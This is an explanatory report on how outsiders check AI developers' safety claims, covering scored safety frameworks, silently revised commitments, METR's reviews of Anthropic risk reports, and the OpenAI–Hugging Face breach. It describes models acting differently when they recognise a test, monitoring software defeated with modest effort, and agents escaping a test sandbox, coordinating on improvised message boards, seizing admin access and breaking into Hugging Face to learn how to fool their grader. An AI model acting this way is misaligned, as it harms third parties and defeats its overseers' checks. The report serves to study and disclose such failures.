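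Researchers also know little about how well the programme works. Toffel and Short note that in 2004, almost three decades after it began, GAO reported that the FAA and NASA had no formal national evaluation programme for its overall effectiveness. The programme has produced many useful warnings, but it is harder to say how many accidents it has prevented.

### Leniency for corporate crime

The US Justice Department makes companies an offer much like the EPA's for crimes such as bribery and fraud. Under terms its Criminal Division revised in May 2025, prosecutors will decline to bring charges if a company voluntarily discloses the crime, cooperates fully and promptly corrects the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances such as an especially serious offence. Earlier versions offered only a presumption against charges. Crowell & Moring's *Aligning With EPA's Compliance-First Enforcement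 Policy* points out that the EPA's emphasis on self-reporting is in line with these efforts.

As under the Audit Policy, a company that qualifies for the offer avoids punishment but still has to give up its illegal profits. It also has to compensate victims. A company that comes forward in good faith but narrowly misses the requirements, for example because prosecutors already knew about the crime, can get a 75% smaller fine and an agreement not to prosecute.

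Companies whose illegal profits are large compared with the fine therefore have the least reason to confess, as under the Audit Policy. The threat of prison for executives could change that, but those executives may be the ones who decide whether to confess.

There is limited evidence on whether such offers work. The department began a trial of more generous terms for foreign bribery in 2016. It received 30 voluntary disclosures over the next 18 months, up from 18 in the 18 months before the trial, Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein announced in 2017. The increase is consistent with the offers working, but there was no comparison group, and companies may have disclosed more because they expected more prosecutions. The count also doesn't show how many companies found bribery and stayed silent.

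In August 2024 the Criminal Division also began offering rewards to whistleblowers. If an employee reports a crime both inside the company and to the department, the company has 120 days from the internal report to disclose the crime and still qualify for leniency. This makes silence riskier, because managers who receive an internal report can't know whether the employee has already gone to prosecutors.

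## What AI developers' published safety documents leave out or change

Several groups have studied the safety documents that AI developers publish, because there are few independent records of AI safety to compare with developers' reports. These studies can show what a company left out, changed or promised, but not whether its statements are true.

### What safety frameworks leave out

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, decides which ones are acceptable, reduces them and supervises its own decisions. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and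 100% if it meets the highest possible standard, and tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a commitment such as "we will".

Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, the Emirati company G42 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The other seven scored between 8% and 18%. These scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. But a company that matched the highest score on each criterion would reach 54%, three times the median, so most companies could promise much more just by adopting commitments their competitors have already made.

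Some of the gaps affect how far outsiders can trust the companies' reports. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, because the companies used words such as "severe" and "acceptable", which outsiders cannot test.

One researcher scored three of the four areas and another scored the fourth. Two more reviewed all the scores, and the team discussed them until few disagreements remained. The study does not report how often the raters agreed before these discussions, so a gap of a few points between two companies may mean little. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third, and the study discloses this conflict of interest. The researchers published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check them.

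A company can score well for a detailed framework that its staff ignore, while one that tests its models carefully can score poorly because its framework is short and vague. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and cite xAI, which committed in its framework to sharing test results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card. Ambitious promises may also be easier to make for companies whose models are too weak to trigger them. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five leading developers.

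System cards have similar gaps. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, a proposal for a leading AI research conference, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) list the evidence that developers typically withhold. For example, a developer might report that its model refuses 94% of harmful requests, but not publish the requests or the instructions it gave to the people who judged the answers. It might report that outside testers found the model's help with weapons did not exceed a set danger threshold, but not how they tested the model or why it chose that threshold. Without this information, nobody else can repeat the tests.

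Developers have a good reason to keep some safety evidence private, since publishing requests that get past a model's safeguards would help attackers. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest showing such material to approved reviewers in confidence. They argue for a policy and use illustrative claims, so their paper doesn't establish how often each kind of evidence is missing.

### Two indices of disclosure and safety practice

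*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of Stanford's index, scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main models. Its 100 indicators cover topics such as training data, computing power, risk tests and how people use the model. The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon were all in a middle group that averaged 36.

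The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. It later fell, partly because the project added new indicators, raised the standard for several others, and scored some companies for the first time, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025.

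No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used. This matters for safety results because a model that saw a test's dangerous requests during training might refuse them but still answer new ones.

Companies that prepared their own reports for the index scored considerably higher than those whose information the researchers had to collect themselves, so the scores partly measure the effort put into reporting. IBM's score of 95 shows that it published a lot, not that its models are safe or that everything it published is true.

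The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers safety practices more broadly. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

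Some of this index uses evidence that companies don't control, such as results on outside safety tests and news reports of harmful incidents. For most of the rest, the institute relies on the companies' own documents and on a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Answering the survey is one of the indicators. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and "must assume official reports are truthful".

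### Changes that developers did not announce

The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to unilaterally pause development if their models became too dangerous. Someone who read only the current frameworks would not know this. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often developers disclose such changes.

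Zhu collected the public versions of all twelve companies' frameworks. Seven companies had published more than one version, and Zhu traced twelve of their revisions, one commitment at a time. A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who was responsible, how binding it was, what the company would publish or what would follow from a test result. Zhu then compared each material change with the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, and classified it in one of three ways:

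- **Announced:** a reader of the account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Meta's changelog states that its response to a high-risk model went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
- **Partially announced:** the reader would learn that something in that area had changed, but not how. Microsoft went from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to doing so at least every twelve, and described this as "adjusting the update cadence".
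- **Silent:** the reader would learn nothing about the change. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version had only an optional clause on outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentioned the difference.

Companies published accounts of eight of the twelve revisions. These eight revisions contained 392 material changes, of which the companies announced 36%, partially announced 34% and did not mention 30%. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them.

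| Developer | Material changes | Silent or partially announced | Silent | Weakened, as a share of changes to existing commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 165 | 62% | 24% | 88% |
| Google DeepMind | 59 | 63% | 27% | 59% |
| Meta | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
| OpenAI | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| xAI | 88 | No account | No account | 65% |

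The table makes Anthropic look less open than it was because it leaves out five revisions for which Anthropic published a redline, a copy with every edit marked. Zhu checked one of these revisions, from version 3.0 to 3.1. Its redline showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's two written summaries left out one and described another vaguely.

Anthropic did not publish a redline for version 3.0, its largest revision, although it wrote more than 14,000 words about it. It explained why it was giving up its promise to pause on its own, but did not mention that it had also dropped a promise to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

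Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. This figure includes some changes that went in both directions, which Zhu counted as weakenings. Without those, it is 70%. The 75% figure excludes the 173 commitments that companies added. If every addition counts as a strengthening, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes.

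Developers were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. They did not fully announce 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. They said nothing at all about 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings, so most of the difference comes from partial announcements. Companies were more likely to mention a change without saying which direction it went when they had weakened something. Zhu doesn't infer that they intended to hide changes, since the people who write changelogs may be keener to describe new measures.

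Developers replaced nine files with altered ones under the same label, without a new version number. Most of the edits were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta removed wording that had extended its framework to models that match, but do not exceed, the most advanced ones.

Zhu's percentages depend on judgement. Anthropic's Claude models first classified the changes and Zhu reviewed many of the results, but no second person classified the changes independently. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the share of silent changes fell from 53% to 30%, mostly because Zhu now counted vague announcements as partial ones. The combined share of silent and partially announced changes is more dependable, since it fell only from 67% to 64%. However, it drops to 49% when changes are counted by section of the framework instead of by commitment.

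### Whether companies kept earlier promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models for dangers before release and protecting the files that contain a trained model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions to check whether the companies had kept them. A commitment counted as kept only if the company itself had published enough evidence by the end of 2024. Two researchers answered every question separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

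The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed much later than the others, scored 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their model files, averaging 17%, and eleven of them scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a careful company might avoid describing its security in public. The researchers relied on companies' own statements and excluded news reports and outside analyses, so a company could earn a point without keeping its promise. Companies that made no audio or images automatically got full marks for helping people recognise AI-generated audio and images. The researchers also gave credit for steps in the right direction even if the company's other conduct contradicted them.

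A promise to publish is much easier to check. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Twelve did, but Stelling and colleagues name six that did not, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Z.ai still had not published one when the Future of Life Institute graded it in 2026.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Vague wording can make it impossible to tell whether a company has followed its framework. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" level of cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore violated SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI denied this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

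According to the Midas Project, the High rating required OpenAI to add safeguards against GPT-5.3-Codex itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI did not appear to have added them. It replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that a model needed these safeguards only if it combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy. It had included this interpretation of the framework in the system card it published with the model.

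An outsider can check compliance under the Midas Project's interpretation by comparing OpenAI's risk rating with the safeguards it describes. OpenAI's interpretation also requires knowing whether the model has long-range autonomy, which OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure. The company relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global tests of autonomous work. Even someone who accepted OpenAI's interpretation could not confirm from the published documents that the company had complied.

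Several critics, including Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, thought the original wording was clear. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* lists the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler among them. The Midas Project, which published the article, also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before releasing the model. In OpenAI's favour, it disclosed its interpretation on release, and its critics could make their case because it had published both the framework and the system card.

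California's attorney general can investigate such complaints, but the office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Gallagher later pointed out that no independent body can settle a dispute like this before a model's release.

A numerical limit is easier to test. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that said it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model, but anyone could see that the score was over the limit. In June 2026, according to Zhu, xAI replaced the number with a general statement about acceptable risk. As a result, a MASK score alone can no longer show that a model breaks xAI's rule.

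However, a firm limit can give a company a reason to understate how dangerous its models are. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design Anthropic's original framework, said that it put the company under "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models did not have the capabilities in question. Anthropic would have had to slow down while its competitors kept going if a model had crossed certain thresholds. Karnofsky did not believe that this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But German banks gave lower estimates of risk when those estimates determined how much capital they needed, and AI developers may respond to similar pressure in the same way. A framework with strict thresholds would score well in a study of documents, yet a company's risk ratings under it could be less reliable than ratings that have no consequences for the company.

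## What outside reviewers found when they checked AI risk reports

Reviewers who see a developer's unpublished material can judge its conclusions better than people who read only the published documents. METR, a third-party evaluator, has done the longest public series of such reviews, examining Anthropic's risk reports five times between October 2025 and November 2026.

METR had to judge both whether Anthropic was right about the level of risk and whether its report gave enough evidence for that conclusion. More than once, METR found that a company was right about a risk but had argued for its conclusion badly.

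### The first two reviews

In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues published Anthropic's first report of this kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. It covered sabotage risk, the danger that a model acting on its own contributes to a catastrophe. They described the report as practice for obligations that Anthropic might later have under its safety framework, and concluded that the risk from the models in use that summer was very low but not fully negligible.

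For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided redacted and unredacted drafts, its internal review and interviews with staff. METR could therefore see what the public version left out, and it agreed that the risk was low. During the process, Anthropic revised its report and METR revised its review. This probably improved the report, but it makes it harder to tell how reliable the report would have been without outside review.

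The second review, in March 2026, covered a sabotage report on the model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR five passages that it had removed from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR (2026). METR also used its own evidence, including its measurement of the length of software tasks the model could complete. It disagreed with Anthropic mainly about the tests of the model's behaviour. If Opus 4.6 could recognise a test, its good behaviour in tests would be weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

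Anthropic again changed its report in response. This time, METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February 11 and March 3 versions and listed how the reviews differed, so readers could see what METR had thought before Anthropic made its corrections.

### Agreement with the conclusion but not the evidence

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published that May, drew on unpublished material from Anthropic. METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged the evidence in the report inadequate. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied on that evidence alone.

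One problem was Anthropic's survey of its staff about their use of the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. Its earlier research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

The miscount is a clear factual error, but the small sample matters more. Suppose Norvane asks ten randomly chosen employees whether its model could replace a researcher. Nine say no and one doesn't answer, but Norvane reports ten noes. By the formula for audit samples, nine noes give 95% confidence that fewer than 28% of all staff would say yes. Ten noes would lower that limit only to 26%. Correcting the error would barely change the result, since in either case a quarter of the staff could still think the model could replace a researcher.

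METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had considered the danger from AI that fully automates research, but AI could contribute to the same danger well before that point by greatly speeding up research.

METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release. METR's own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not carry out research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of those fields. The lack of such reports only becomes evidence months after a release, so it can't help a company decide whether to release a model.

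### Weaker safeguards than the public could see

In its next risk report, published in August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic supported the rating in its *Risk Report* (2026) by arguing that its models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that serious hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent many kinds of catastrophic harm.

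In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

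A reviewer's reason for agreeing with a risk report matters because models keep improving. If a model is safe only because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, its safety is little evidence that the next model will be safe. Good safeguards might protect against both models.

The internal version of the report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public therefore saw the same overall rating as METR but a more favourable picture of the safeguards, and nobody could have found the omission by studying the published report.

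Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed its publication. It made no redactions, and METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions. The published criticism suggests that Anthropic didn't use its veto to suppress bad news in this case. Still, if a developer can veto reviews, the public may see only the ones the developer is willing to accept.

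Anthropic could edit the summary of METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, though METR wrote the first draft and approved the final text (METR, 2026). METR mostly reviewed Anthropic's own evidence rather than verifying it. That evidence consisted of scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own, for which it had access to the model for ten business days.

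### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of its August 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold at about that point. As Ajeya Cotra of METR summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects its models to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

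The private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

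The public statement was accurate as a best guess, but it would have been just as accurate if the estimate had been 1.2. Readers could not tell from it that Anthropic thought the true value might already have passed 2. No method used so far can distinguish 1.97 from 2. In Gujarat, auditors' readings just below the legal limit were a sign of false reporting, but those readings formed a pattern across many plants. A single estimate just below a threshold is a reason to ask for the underlying figures, but it isn't evidence that someone adjusted them.

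In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR again assessed the level of risk separately from Anthropic's argument for it. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

On the same day, METR published its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff had worked on it from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed Anthropic's staff about 15 times and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free. METR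 did not test the unreleased models itself.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark figures come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score.

| What the estimate measures | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement of Anthropic's progress | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also possible |
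| Anthropic's benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| The same scores, with other choices of method | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Benchmark scores including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| How much faster Anthropic's staff felt they worked | About 12 times |

The last figure comes from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. It doesn't necessarily conflict with the others. Cotra points out that progress depends on computing power to test ideas as well as on researchers' work. Suppose that software must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress, and that researchers' work and computing power contribute equally to that improvement. In Cotra's simple model, the work must then speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten times because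 new ideas become harder to find. A developer that reported only that AI had made "research" faster could therefore mean a speedup of anywhere from 2 to 12 times.

METR's estimate suggests that Anthropic's August statement was soon out of date. It does not show that the statement was false, since it covers a later period and measures the models' progress. By early November, Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded on November 6 that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. Anthropic was moving towards that announcement before METR published, so the review may not have caused it.

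### Evidence that readers could not check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's conclusions but omits much of the evidence for them. Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

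The redactions affected some conclusions more than others. METR published its analysis of the benchmark scores, so outsiders can check how it reached 1.9. METR also estimated that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, but Cotra, who read only the redacted version, notes that the reasons for attributing most of it to AI are missing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of what might slow progress.

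Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it. This is a particular problem because, according to METR, much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it. Other experts might have interpreted it differently.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to move faster. This reason is plausible, and it could be about safety as well as commercial advantage. But it would apply equally to evidence favourable and unfavourable to Anthropic, so readers can't tell from a redaction which kind was removed.

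METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is better than a review that a company can edit or veto without readers knowing what changed, but readers still can't check the findings.

The reviews also took time. METR's November review appeared almost 12 weeks after the August report, and almost four months after the date as of which the report described risks. By then, METR had published evaluations of two newer models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

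### One assessment of four companies

A company that writes a risk report chooses which claims to make, and its reviewer mostly responds to those claims. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR instead chose the question and asked it of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks. The report examined the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which AI agents operate inside a company without its permission or control.

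The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and study unpublished evidence about how they controlled their agents. METR organised its findings around what harm agents could do, why they might try, and whether they would have an opportunity. It also surveyed 349 researchers, engineers and managers about their use of AI. Each company received a private report and could choose which of its unpublished evidence METR published. The companies had no editorial control over the text, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, it had redacted nothing else important to its conclusions.

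One METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for serious misbehaviour. METR (2026) reports that the researcher found ways to defeat the software with modest effort, but concluded that this would be very hard for current models. This was closer to verification than reading a risk report, because METR tested the safeguard itself instead of Anthropic's description of it. Such testing may also give Anthropic time to fix weaknesses before models become capable enough to exploit them.

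METR's list of publications shows how unevenly outsiders have examined the industry. All five of its reviews of company risk reports concern Anthropic. Its OpenAI publications cover particular models, a test of the company's internal monitoring and an investigation of an incident. Google and Meta took part in the four-company assessment, but the list includes no separate review of either company's safety claims. METR also names Amazon as a past partner in pilot risk assessments. The list includes no comparable review of xAI, Microsoft, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai.

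Other organisations may have tested those companies' models, but that is different from checking a company's account of its safeguards. Anthropic has more published faults in its risk reports partly because it wrote such reports and let METR read the private versions. The lack of similar published faults for developers that never allowed a review is no reason to trust them more.

### Models that recognise a test

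A developer who reports test results honestly and a reviewer who checks them carefully can both still be wrong about the model if it behaves better when it recognises a test.

Suppose Norvane's model breaks its rules in 5% of real sessions. In the worst case, it recognises 96% of Norvane's tests and always behaves well in those. It breaks the rules in 5% of the remaining 4%, or 0.2% of all test sessions. Norvane truthfully reports 0.2%, although the rate in real use is 25 times higher. An outside evaluator who repeats the tests will confirm a figure of about 0.2%. US air monitors gave accurate but similarly misleading readings when cities knew the monitoring schedule.

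The 96% in this example is a real figure for a different measure. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment test. Considering this doesn't necessarily change how a model behaves, so the true error may be much smaller than Norvane's.

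Evaluators can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognizes it is being tested. But AISI found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In the technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening faster than they expected. Evaluators may therefore find fewer signs that models recognize tests, even if models are doing so more often.

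Anthropic's August report acknowledges this limit, listing among the weaknesses of its argument that test recognition "may be more prevalent than we believe". METR had raised the problem in March. More access to the company's test results would not solve it, because the results themselves may be misleading. Evidence from ordinary use is more helpful, since a model is less likely to treat it as a test, but the developer still has to notice any misbehaviour.

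Companies also miss simpler failures. In August, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the coverage of a classifier, an automated filter meant to catch dangerous requests. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and it revised its earlier assessment of one category of chemical and biological risk for the worse. METR's reviews covered other parts of the risk reports. The earlier assessment was an honest mistake, but unlike a misleading test result, it could have been found by an outsider who checked whether the filter was running.

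### Whether to verify claims or publish evidence first

Cotra has argued that most of AI companies' current safety claims are too vague to verify, and that it matters more for companies to publish their evidence. Suppose an auditor with complete access to Norvane examines its claim that a risk is "low". The auditor can confirm that Norvane's experts believe the claim and followed the company's procedures. But if nobody has defined "low", the auditor can't show that the claim is true or false, and certifying it might make it look better supported than it is.

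METR's reviews give this argument some support. METR and Anthropic agreed on several ratings but disagreed about the reasons for them, so a statement that METR had confirmed the ratings would have left out the most useful findings. Published numbers also helped people who had no special access. Cotra compared METR's public estimate with Anthropic's written threshold and concluded that the company appeared to have crossed it, four days before Anthropic announced that it had.

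The case for verification now is that companies choose which evidence to publish. Anthropic's public report left out the examples that made its monitoring look weaker, and METR learned of them only because it saw the private version. Publishing more evidence would not have corrected readers' impression of the monitoring unless it included those examples. Some material also has to stay confidential, so a trusted reviewer may be the only outsider who can check it.

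Many safety claims are already specific enough to verify. An outsider can check how many employees answered a survey, whether a filter was running, or whether a company ran a test before it released a model. An auditor could start with those facts while developers work out what they mean by "low". If developers also published the definition and estimate behind each rating, a reviewer could test the rating, as METR did when it calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures.

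## How AI incidents were reported, and what later came out

When an AI agent breaks into another organisation's computers, the victim has records that the developer doesn't control. Outsiders can therefore verify some incident reports more easily than a claim that a risk is "low". The best-documented case is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, because the victim, the developer and outside investigators all published accounts within six weeks.

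### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's infrastructure and spread through it over a weekend. The company had logged more than 17,000 events in the attack and had reported it to law enforcement, but did not know which model was behind it.

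The agents were OpenAI's, but OpenAI didn't know this yet. It had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit flaws in software, in an environment meant to keep agents off the internet and apart from each other. The agents got around both restrictions. OpenAI wrote in its technical report of August 26 that it contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its own data. On July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI.

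The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials that the agents had collected, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials in response to a break-in, and had found the address of an OpenAI server in its records. The two companies were probably investigating the same incident, and OpenAI said so publicly on July 21. OpenAI discovered its agents' role nine days after the break-in began and disclosed it a day later.

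OpenAI had received earlier warnings. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring alert led staff to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using an internal service as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity crashed that service, and staff discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on July 7. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood why the message board mattered.

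OpenAI did not mention any of these warnings in its first public statement. It said its security team had discovered the activity internally, which was true of the July 19 alert but made its monitoring seem closer than it was. Five weeks later, OpenAI itself disclosed the missing facts and admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

### What changed between the accounts

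METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, published the 91-page *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report. Both documents contain much that OpenAI left out of its first statement. OpenAI (2026) described its findings in that statement as preliminary and promised more, so a missing detail is not necessarily an error. The table therefore separates additions from corrections.

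| | OpenAI's statement of July 21 | Later accounts | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | Not given | About 1,200 used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack | Addition |
| Duration | No dates given | Agents reached the internet on July 8 and were in Hugging Face's systems on July 11–13; message boards began in May | Addition |
| Systems affected | OpenAI's research environment and Hugging Face | Also four accounts on four other services, and further intrusions into OpenAI's own systems up to July 19 | Addition |
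| Main model | A "pre-release model" | A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release | Correction |
| Motive | To find solutions to the test | Mainly to learn how the test was scored, according to METR | Dispute |

In its first notice, Hugging Face reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and said it was still checking whether the attack had affected customers. OpenAI later reported that agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach argues that the public account changed because the evidence changed, and that Hugging Face's first notice expressed the right level of certainty.

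OpenAI's one clear correction concerned the main model. The term "pre-release" had suggested that customers would soon be using it, but on July 28 OpenAI explained that it was only a prototype and that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. The technical report added that on July 19 another internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's next public model, Astra, had regained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own services. The two statements are consistent, because this model did not attack Hugging Face and OpenAI did not plan to release that version. But a reader worried about Astra would have wanted to know about the July 19 incident too, and probably would not have guessed it from the July 28 statement.

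The accounts differ most on motive. In July, OpenAI wrote that all the evidence suggested its models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". METR found that within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers. But they expected the scoring program to read the records of their work and reject answers not obtained in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked so they could fool it.

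METR used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. By this classification, 97 were interested in the scoring program and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts. The program was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or attempts for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely, but they suggest that OpenAI described a real motive and was wrong to present it as the only one. OpenAI's technical report still describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions, though it also mentions attempts to trick the scoring system.

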